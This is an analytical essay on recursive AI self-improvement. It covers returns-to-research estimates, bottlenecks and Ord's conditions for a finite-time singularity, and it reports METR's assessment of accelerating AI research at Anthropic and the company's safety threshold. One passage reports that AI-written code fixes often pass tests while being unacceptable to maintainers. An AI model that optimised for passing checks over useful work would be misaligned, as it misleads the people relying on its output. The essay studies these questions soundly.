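The count of authors is the weakest part of the AI estimates. In a young field it rises quickly because it starts from almost nothing. A wider count, such as everyone working on machine learning, would rise more slowly and give higher estimated returns. Counting authors can also make returns look too high, because laboratories ran more and larger experiments during these years, and some of the progress credited to additional researchers probably came from additional computing. If the true research input in computer vision grew one and a half times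 as fast as the number of authors, the simple ratio falls from 1.45 to just under 1.

Efficiency is also hard to measure, and a single doubling time averages over differences between systems and tasks. A new method may save much more computation in a large system than in a small one, and researchers may improve quickly on a narrow test while making less progress on the wider problem.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later essay, gives further estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. These estimates put a lot of probability on returns above 1, but their ranges still include values below 1, and the essay calls the measures of research inputs and outputs "very imperfect".

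Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up progress. A more detailed model by Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, adds the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. Both studies draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence that returns exceed 1. If those estimates are too high, the forecasts are too high as well.

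*Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson wrote with Kirk-Giannini, presents its own model of when strong growth would occur and concludes only that the singularity hypothesis "continues to demand serious attention". The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't justify confidence that λ/β is above 1 for AI research, and it gives even less reason to be confident that the ratio is below 1.

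The ratio also doesn't determine the speed of an explosion, which depends on the difference between λ and β. The ratio is 1.4 both when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.35 and β is 0.25, but the worked example reaches infinity after five years with the first pair and ten with the second. For computer vision, the 90% range for λ is 0.29 to 6.0. Most of that range is above 1, where doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, and Jones's model normally excludes such values. The data barely constrain λ on its own, so they are little help in estimating how soon an explosion would come.

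A value slightly below 1 would slow the loop only gradually. If AI research had the same exponents as Stockfish, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. After ten doublings, the software would be about a thousand times as efficient and still improving at more than half its original percentage rate. How far the loop got would then depend less on diminishing returns than on whether the laboratory had enough computing power for all those researchers to test their ideas.

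## Bottlenecks, physical limits and the time each round takes

A laboratory could run a million AI researchers and still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Any step or input that people can't speed up is a bottleneck, and it limits the speed of the whole process.

### One slow step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, programming and analysis and 10 spent waiting for test models to train. If AI does the intellectual work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and if AI does it a hundred times as fast, just under 11. Even if the intellectual work becomes instantaneous, the 10 days of waiting remain, so the project can never be completed more than ten times as fast as before.

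Thorstad uses this arithmetic as one of his reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis, and credits the idea to Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In his version, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the others can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. This is correct if every process takes equally long. In general, the limit depends on the share of time taken by the processes that can't run faster, and one slow step out of a hundred could take up half the total. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

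Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to a whole economy. Since the Second World War, computers have become about a hundred billion times faster, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, partly because thermodynamics limits how much heat they can turn into work. Yet economic growth did not speed up. They argue that if the economy needs both computing and power, growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". Even if a superintelligence did most tasks infinitely well, the remaining tasks would limit growth in the same way.

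Their result changes if plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. In one of their examples, output can then reach infinity when machines do only half the tasks. (Charles Jones has since noted that a step in the published proof was wrong, and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one.)

A tenfold limit also allows a great deal of change. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and did nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

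The slow part of the work may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that get more AI research out of each unit of computing from those that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. Greater efficiency speeds up work AI already does, but the tasks left to people still limit the overall speed-up, and greater capability raises that limit by moving some of those tasks to AI. If the slow part of a 100-day project falls from ten days to one, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

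### Spending more on the slow part

A laboratory that saves money on automated tasks can spend it on other tasks. Benjamin Jones models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He assumes that a third of research spending now goes to machines and materials and the rest to people, and that tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of the old budget spent on the other tasks | Speed-up |
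|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and nine-tenths of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The last speed-up is so large because the saving counts twice. The remaining tasks used to take a fifteenth of the budget, so making everything else instantaneous speeds up research fifteenfold. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on those tasks, which speeds them up another fifteenfold.

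This works only if fifteen times the money buys fifteen times as much of the scarce input. Benjamin Jones takes wages and prices as given, which is reasonable for one small laboratory but less so for the leading AI companies, which compete for the same few researchers and the same chips. If they couldn't buy any more of the scarce input, the speed-up in the last row would be 15.

His evidence that bottlenecks are strong comes partly from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field behaved roughly as Amdahl's law implies. That study looked at how researchers' contributions combine in teams, so it may not apply to machines. He adds that in his own work a computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster.

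He expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics much less. AI research is somewhere in between, because most of the work is software but researchers have to test their ideas on expensive machines.

### Computing power for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three uses of computing power that could become bottlenecks for a laboratory: running experiments, running its AI researchers and training finished models. Most of the debate has been about experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of computing power for experiments one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

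How serious the shortage would be depends on whether computing and researchers are substitutes or complements. Lorries and drivers are complements, because a firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing from an eleventh driver. Computing and researchers would be substitutes if a larger research staff could make do with fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully or testing ideas on small models. The elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for capital and labour, measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

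The table shows how much total research effort increases when a laboratory adds researchers but no computing, if both inputs start with equal weight.

| Increase in researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 1,000-fold | 250,500-fold |

Adding researchers can at most double the research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but can increase it without limit if the elasticity is 2.

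Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more computing per employee.

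In the baseline version, research depends on the total amount of computing, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. A software explosion would then only require the returns to research, λ/β, to be above 1.

In their other version, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The elasticity is then estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. Growth could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of people could cause an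 explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI used a third as much computing for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number. They admit that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate's very close fit to the data isn't reassuring either, because the same training figures appear on both sides of the equation.

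The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. A different method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call their results qualitatively similar in all these checks, but an elasticity below 1 implies a limit on research effort.

That limit could still be very high. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would let research effort grow roughly 300-fold before a shortage of computing stopped it, although getting close to the limit would take an astronomical number of researchers. A thousandfold increase in researchers would produce about sixteen times the effort. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 determines if growth can continue forever, but its exact value is more useful for predicting the next few years.

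How much computing limits AI research depends heavily on whether lessons from small models apply to large ones. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a leading model by testing it at a thousandth of the size, the same computing allows a thousand times as many experiments. AI researchers that made such predictions better than people do would ease the bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the current evidence on computing mixed, which seems fair.

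### Solomonoff's example

Bottlenecks also put a minimum on how long each round of self-improvement takes. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

One of his examples comes from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which forecast that general AI would arrive between 2022 and 2076. As in Yudkowsky's example of accelerating computers, once AI takes over the work of making computers faster, their speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

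The twentieth doubling would take two minutes. In that time, the researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

### Why infinity requires ever shorter rounds

Most models hide this problem because they use differential equations, in which every improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can contribute. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. In the continuous version, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, growth looks like this:

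| Year | Continuous improvement | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 2 |
| 2 | | 6 |
| 3 | | 42 |
| 4 | | 1,806 |
| 5 | | 3,263,442 |

The yearly version never reaches infinity, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never take less than some minimum time, even a second.

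Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to capability. Then capability has a finite-time singularity if and only if

Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite,

where both sums run over infinitely many rounds. In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any limit. Falling short on one condition can't be made up by doing better on the other.

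Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the time condition, because their total approaches two years. The condition fails if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because that total grows without limit.

Ord gives two examples that differ only slightly in timing. In the first, round n takes 1/n and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability, yet a singularity occurs, after about a century if the unit of time is a year. A million rounds into this second example, capability has risen by only about 14. A forecast of a singularity can therefore give very little information about how powerful the machines will be for most of the time before it.

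Shrinking doubling times are not enough for a singularity either. In the table above, capability doubles about once in the first year and almost eleven times in the fifth, although every round takes a full year.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite

Even with continuous improvement, faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity. Ord's main example is

growth in A = A × log(A)

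The percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit as A grows, so A grows faster than exponentially. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. This is the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil expected.

In a continuous equation, A reaches infinity if the times its small increases take add up to a finite total. Each time is the size of the increase divided by the speed of growth at that point. The total is finite if growth is proportional to A², or to A raised to any other fixed power above 1, as in the software loop when λ is greater than β. If growth is proportional to A × log(A), which is also faster than exponential, the total is infinite and A never reaches infinity. Models that use only powers of A therefore make all faster-than-exponential growth look like a singularity.

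In continuous models, only a narrow range of growth rates, such as A × log(A), produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. When progress comes in separate rounds, Ord considers this kind of growth the default, because he thinks the time each round takes is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

A round of improvement can already take only seconds when a model rewrites the software around it, such as its instructions and tools. But a model that keeps doing this without changing itself will probably run out of improvements quickly. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop and use, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

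### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster, machine pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

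For example, suppose that every round doubles capability, the first takes twelve months and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, capability would become infinite after 60 months. With the minimum, the rounds stop getting shorter after about 56 months, when capability has grown roughly 4,100-fold. By month 60 it has grown about 65,000-fold and is doubling every month.

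The lack of a singularity would make little difference to people living through those five years. The minimum matters more afterwards, because people have a better chance of predicting what comes next when growth continues at a constant rate.

The sequence assumes that each round improves capability by a constant percentage. Ord finds this plausible but doesn't claim to have shown it. If each round added a constant amount instead, the third phase would be linear. Capability could also reach its ceiling before the rounds reach their minimum length, so the machine-paced phase might never happen.

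### What measurements over a few years can show

In this example, a laboratory could not tell from a perfect record of the first ten rounds whether growth was heading for infinity. The tenth round takes about seven weeks, so the record would be the same with or without a minimum round of one month. A singularity depends on infinitely many rounds, and later rounds can always make up for the earlier ones or undo them.

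A rising growth rate doesn't make growth hyperbolic, though many people would call it that. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite.

This also limits what estimates of λ/β can show. They come from a few years of data, and they predict an explosion only on the assumption that the same exponents will hold at much higher levels of capability. Ord still counts a ratio above 1 as evidence for an explosion and a ratio below 1 as evidence against. He would also want to know how the ratio was changing and how far laboratories could shorten each round. Measurements of intelligence are so rough that a ratio near 1 would be almost no evidence either way.

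### Which ceilings are close to human level

Physics does not seem to limit intelligence to anywhere near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power fifty million of them. The brain also had to fit inside a skull and run on whatever food people could find, and engineers don't face those restrictions. Ord's most distant limits are on the scale of stars, but the solar system has only one star, and spreading to others would be slow.

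Chips will hit physical limits much sooner. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. But if chips stopped improving, laboratories could still buy more of them. The end of Moore's law would slow the growth of computing without setting a maximum level of intelligence. Ord adds that even the best possible silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, so a new kind of hardware could allow further improvement.

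Energy and manufacturing mainly limit how fast AI can advance and how many machines can be built. Thorstad lists mining, factory construction and electricity generation among the steps that nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. An AI system might design a better chip in an afternoon, but manufacturing it could take years. For the economy as a whole, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) judged most objections to explosive growth unlikely to be decisive, but left physical bottlenecks in production as an open question.

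A loop that improves only software avoids most of this delay until it runs out of better algorithms or computing power for experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' worth at about 20%. They define a year of progress by the recent pace of software and hardware combined. They support the idea of a software intelligence explosion, but expect the loop to reach a limit at some point.

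Today's algorithms could impose a lower ceiling, because the best possible neural network might be far less capable than the best possible program on the same chips. Nobody knows how far such a network would exceed human ability, or whether it would do so at all in areas such as learning continuously from experience.

A shortage of training data could stop progress close to human level in some subjects. Much of the data is text written by people, which leaves out a lot, such as how a material feels in the hand or why a particular office works the way it does. A model that can only imitate experts has little to learn from once it matches them. Chess programs got past this point because the rules determine who won, but many subjects have no such automatic check. Better algorithms could ease the shortage by getting more out of the same data.

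The need for physical experiments also slows some fields far more than others. A medical trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer is. AI could far surpass people in mathematics while medicine advances only a few times faster than it does now. Some questions would stay hard even with perfect reasoning, because they involve chaotic systems or depend on what other intelligent agents decide.

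The tasks that AI can't yet do are the bottleneck most likely to slow growth near human level. If these tasks are essential, they are weak links that advances elsewhere can't make up for. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that economic growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, his model with Christopher Tonetti allows explosive growth but delays it by about 75 years. AI research probably has fewer weak links than the whole economy, so this delay is a poor guide to how soon a software loop could start.

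Charles Jones also warns that weak links may bring some dangers closer even as they delay the benefits. Economic growth requires almost every link to improve, but breaking one can do enormous damage. Someone could use an AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system, without waiting for better factories or faster medical trials.

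## Measured acceleration in AI research

AI now does enough of the work at the leading laboratories that researchers can look for the self-improvement loop in company records as well as in mathematical models. METR, which tracks AI time horizons, published the most detailed attempt so far on 5 November 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

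### A faster pace and a rising pace

Doubling the speed of AI research would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory's models become twice as good at some task every year. If AI then made the laboratory's research twice as fast, the models would become twice as good every six months, which is faster but still exponential. In an intelligence explosion, the better models would speed up the research again, and the speed-up would keep growing.

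In the last column of the table, the speed-up doubles every year. Research runs at twice its original speed in the first year, four times in the second and sixteen times in the fourth.

| Year | Old pace | Constant twofold speed-up | Speed-up that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | about 1.1 billion |

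After one year, the two faster laboratories have identical results. METR dates the change at Anthropic to about October 2025, so it had roughly one year of faster progress to study. That period is long enough to show that the pace has risen, but it provides little evidence about whether the pace is still rising.

The cause of the acceleration also matters. A laboratory that speeds up because it hired more people, or because somebody had one very good idea, has no feedback loop. A loop also requires the models to get better at something that helps with AI research.

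### How test scores become a pace

To give each model a single score, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many tests. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. It assigns each model an ability, and each test a difficulty and a slope, which shows how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model's chance of success on a test rises along an S-curve as its ability increases relative to the test's difficulty. Statisticians then find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the actual results.

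Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, as an extra Elo point does in chess. If scores rise by a steady number of points per year, those odds therefore grow exponentially. If the yearly gain doubles and then stays constant, the odds still grow exponentially, but at twice the earlier rate.

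The scores are fairly rough. Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. The best available models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this range covers more than seven months of progress. A trend across many models is more reliable than any one score, but a change in the trend that depends on a few recent models needs other supporting evidence.

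### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes the list in METR's public report of what Anthropic shared: test scores for unreleased models, records of how algorithms had become more efficient, internal surveys, and figures for spending on AI agents and for training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR's staff also interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

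The main public finding is that Anthropic's index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on these tests in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

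METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which is based on the scores alone, because it also reflects doubts about what the scores mean. METR's team disagreed, and much of the unpublished evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, but most of the staff on the project came to accept the estimate of about two. According to thezvi, they had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

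Much of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. They make a large difference to the argument because, with only released models on the graph, a sceptic could say that one model, Claude Mythos, was unusually strong and that the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic's technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

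In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Rodriguez says METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, different sets of tests and some models left out, and almost every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up. This makes it less likely that the result is due to a fluke in one test or model, but it doesn't rule out a problem that affects all the tests.

### What made Anthropic faster

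More compute, the obvious explanation, could account for the acceleration only if compute had started growing faster. Anthropic has used more of it every year, including before October 2025, so the earlier pace of progress already reflects steady growth. METR, which had seen the company's figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not find that these causes could explain why the faster pace lasted. By October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would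 have raised it to about 1.7 times.

An earlier statement from Anthropic seems to contradict this. When the company introduced Mythos, which scored well above the previous trend, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Both claims can be true, because researchers developed Mythos using earlier, weaker models. Any help from Mythos itself would show up only in its successors, the models METR added.

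The timing also fits, since the faster progress began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. One employee told METR that his colleagues had found promising directions simply by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. But other things changed at Anthropic in the same months, and there is no way to observe how fast the company would have progressed without Claude. Readers also have to take the 80% largely on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the reasoning from the public version.

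Anthropic's staff describe much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. Infobae says METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

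Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling. If AI did half of all research work twelve times as fast, the whole would go about 1.85 times as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it completely. METR's *Featured Research* describes a broader survey of 349 technical workers, who thought AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR also gives reasons to be sceptical of the size of that effect.

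Experiments should be better than surveys, but they are now hard to run because AI has become so common. In an update to its study of programmers, METR (2026) warned that the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from its second experiment, which had 57 participants and paid $50 an hour. If the people who gain most from AI avoid a study that might make them work without it, the study will underestimate the effect. METR also repeated that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable, so neither experiments nor surveys give a trustworthy number.

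### A steeper line or a single jump

Toby Ord has offered the best alternative reading of the scores. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models did, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line fitted to scores that include such a jump will be too steep. Rodriguez reports that allowing for this reduces Ord's estimate of the speed-up to about 1.4.

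Suppose Anthropic's index used to gain 10 points a year. A speed-up of 1.9 means it gained 19 in the past year. On Ord's reading, roughly 14 of those points came from a faster trend and the other 5 from the jump. If he is right, the index should gain about 14 points over the next year, unless another unusually large run adds a second jump. If the speed-up instead stayed at 1.9, the index would gain another 19 points, and it would gain more if the speed-up grew.

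Ord's figure is inside METR's wider range but outside its confidence interval. This is possible because the confidence interval assumes that a line with a bend in October 2025 is the right model.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores are not METR's main reason for believing in a doubling. They are only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously. That may well be true, and METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, but Ord and other outsiders cannot check. The public evidence supports 1.4 about as well as 1.9.

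The acceleration also looks smaller when rival companies are included. The best score among all companies' released models rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This is about 16 points a year, which is only slightly above the average of 14 since September 2024 and far from a doubling.

The apparent acceleration may reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals. According to thezvi, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores for Mythos to Epoch's scale and found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the comparison meant much. METR accepts catching up as one possible explanation, and another is that Anthropic had tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth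 between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

Catching up explains Anthropic's rise to the level of its rivals, but it can't explain a lead over them. Models 2, 3 and 4 are better than anything Anthropic has released, so the best test would be an index that included every company's internal models, but nobody outside the laboratories can build one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and says he ended up convinced by it.

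### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic committed to having extra precautions in place, including much stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development, by the time AI enabled it to make two years of research progress in one. Whether it has reached that point is therefore both a scientific question and a practical one for the company.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained twofold acceleration, and its document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

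Part of the gap between these statements and METR's finding comes from timing. Anthropic finished training two of the three internal models after the August report, and METR's estimate describes October. The baselines also differ, since Anthropic's August statement compares its research with what people would have managed without AI, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 compares progress with Anthropic's own past. If only 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is still short of a doubling.

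The comparison with the past could also understate AI's contribution. If ideas are getting harder to find, people working without AI in 2026 would have progressed more slowly than they did in 2024 with the same resources, and AI would have made up that loss before adding any visible acceleration. However, Anthropic also has more staff and computing power than it did in 2024, which could make AI's contribution look larger than it is.

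None of this fully excuses the August report. METR read both the public version and a private one, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and according to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Few readers of the public report would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

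Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day METR published. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too.

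He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. Before it appeared, Rodriguez reported that the company had stated in its latest filing for its stock-market flotation that it had now crossed its threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already reached the same conclusion from her colleagues' findings. A company about to sell shares has some incentive to appear to be progressing quickly, but it also has an incentive not to trigger its own expensive commitments, so the admission is hard to dismiss as salesmanship. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access to their models.

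### Work that is hard to mark

All the index scores come from tasks that people can grade quickly, such as writing a program that either passes its tests or fails. METR warns that its estimate may not apply to broader and vaguer work. AI research includes many tasks that are easy to check, such as making a training program run faster, and many that are harder to judge, such as choosing which of fifty ideas should get a month of computing time.

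Passing a test can also be a poor guide to useful work. METR's *Notes* describes a study of software fixes that recent AI agents wrote for a standard programming test. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. If models improved only at passing tests, the index would rise but research would benefit much less.

Tests could also understate acceleration. METR points out that AI's progress on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test can't show further improvement once a model can answer nearly all its questions, and few tests include unsolved problems.

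At least one study has directly tested AI as a researcher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the internal models that METR studied are newer. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's employees told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and shows only early signs of making important contributions on its own.

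In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the usual measures exaggerate AI progress. OpenAI has measured the length of task its agents can complete with 80% success in the company's real work. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend predicted, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with superintelligent machines. By contrast, thezvi and Rodriguez think METR's result puts the world a few months ahead of that scenario.

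Naam and METR looked at different things in different companies. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, while METR assessed only Anthropic. Naam's measure is closer to what a laboratory needs from an AI researcher, because it includes the confusion that comes with real projects. But it covers only four months, and AI could speed up a company a great deal without taking on longer tasks, if people give it many more short ones.

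The laboratories' automation figures suggest that this is happening, though all are self-reported. Anthropic says that Claude led almost none of its research work early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company also says that Claude writes a large majority of the code added to its products and systems, and that its staff now add eight times as much code per day as before AI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

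Code is an input to research, so eight times as much of it doesn't mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code would imply that coding agents alone make each Anthropic researcher somewhat more than twice as productive. His estimate is close to METR's later one, but his is for individual researchers, whose gains could shrink when they have to share computing power.

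### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR worked on, models how AI may speed up AI research and, according to METR, whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Based on his own calculation, Naam thinks the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is for that to happen.

Both calculations came before METR's assessment. Jones's equation gives a rough idea of whether a measured doubling changes the answer. Suppose again that AI labour adds to the work of a fixed number of people with a fixed amount of computing, and that λ is 0.7. The loop accelerates once AI supplies more than β/λ of the labour. The table shows the speed-up over people working alone that the laboratory would already have reached at that share.

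| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | AI's share of labour at the threshold | Speed-up at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 86% | 3.9 |
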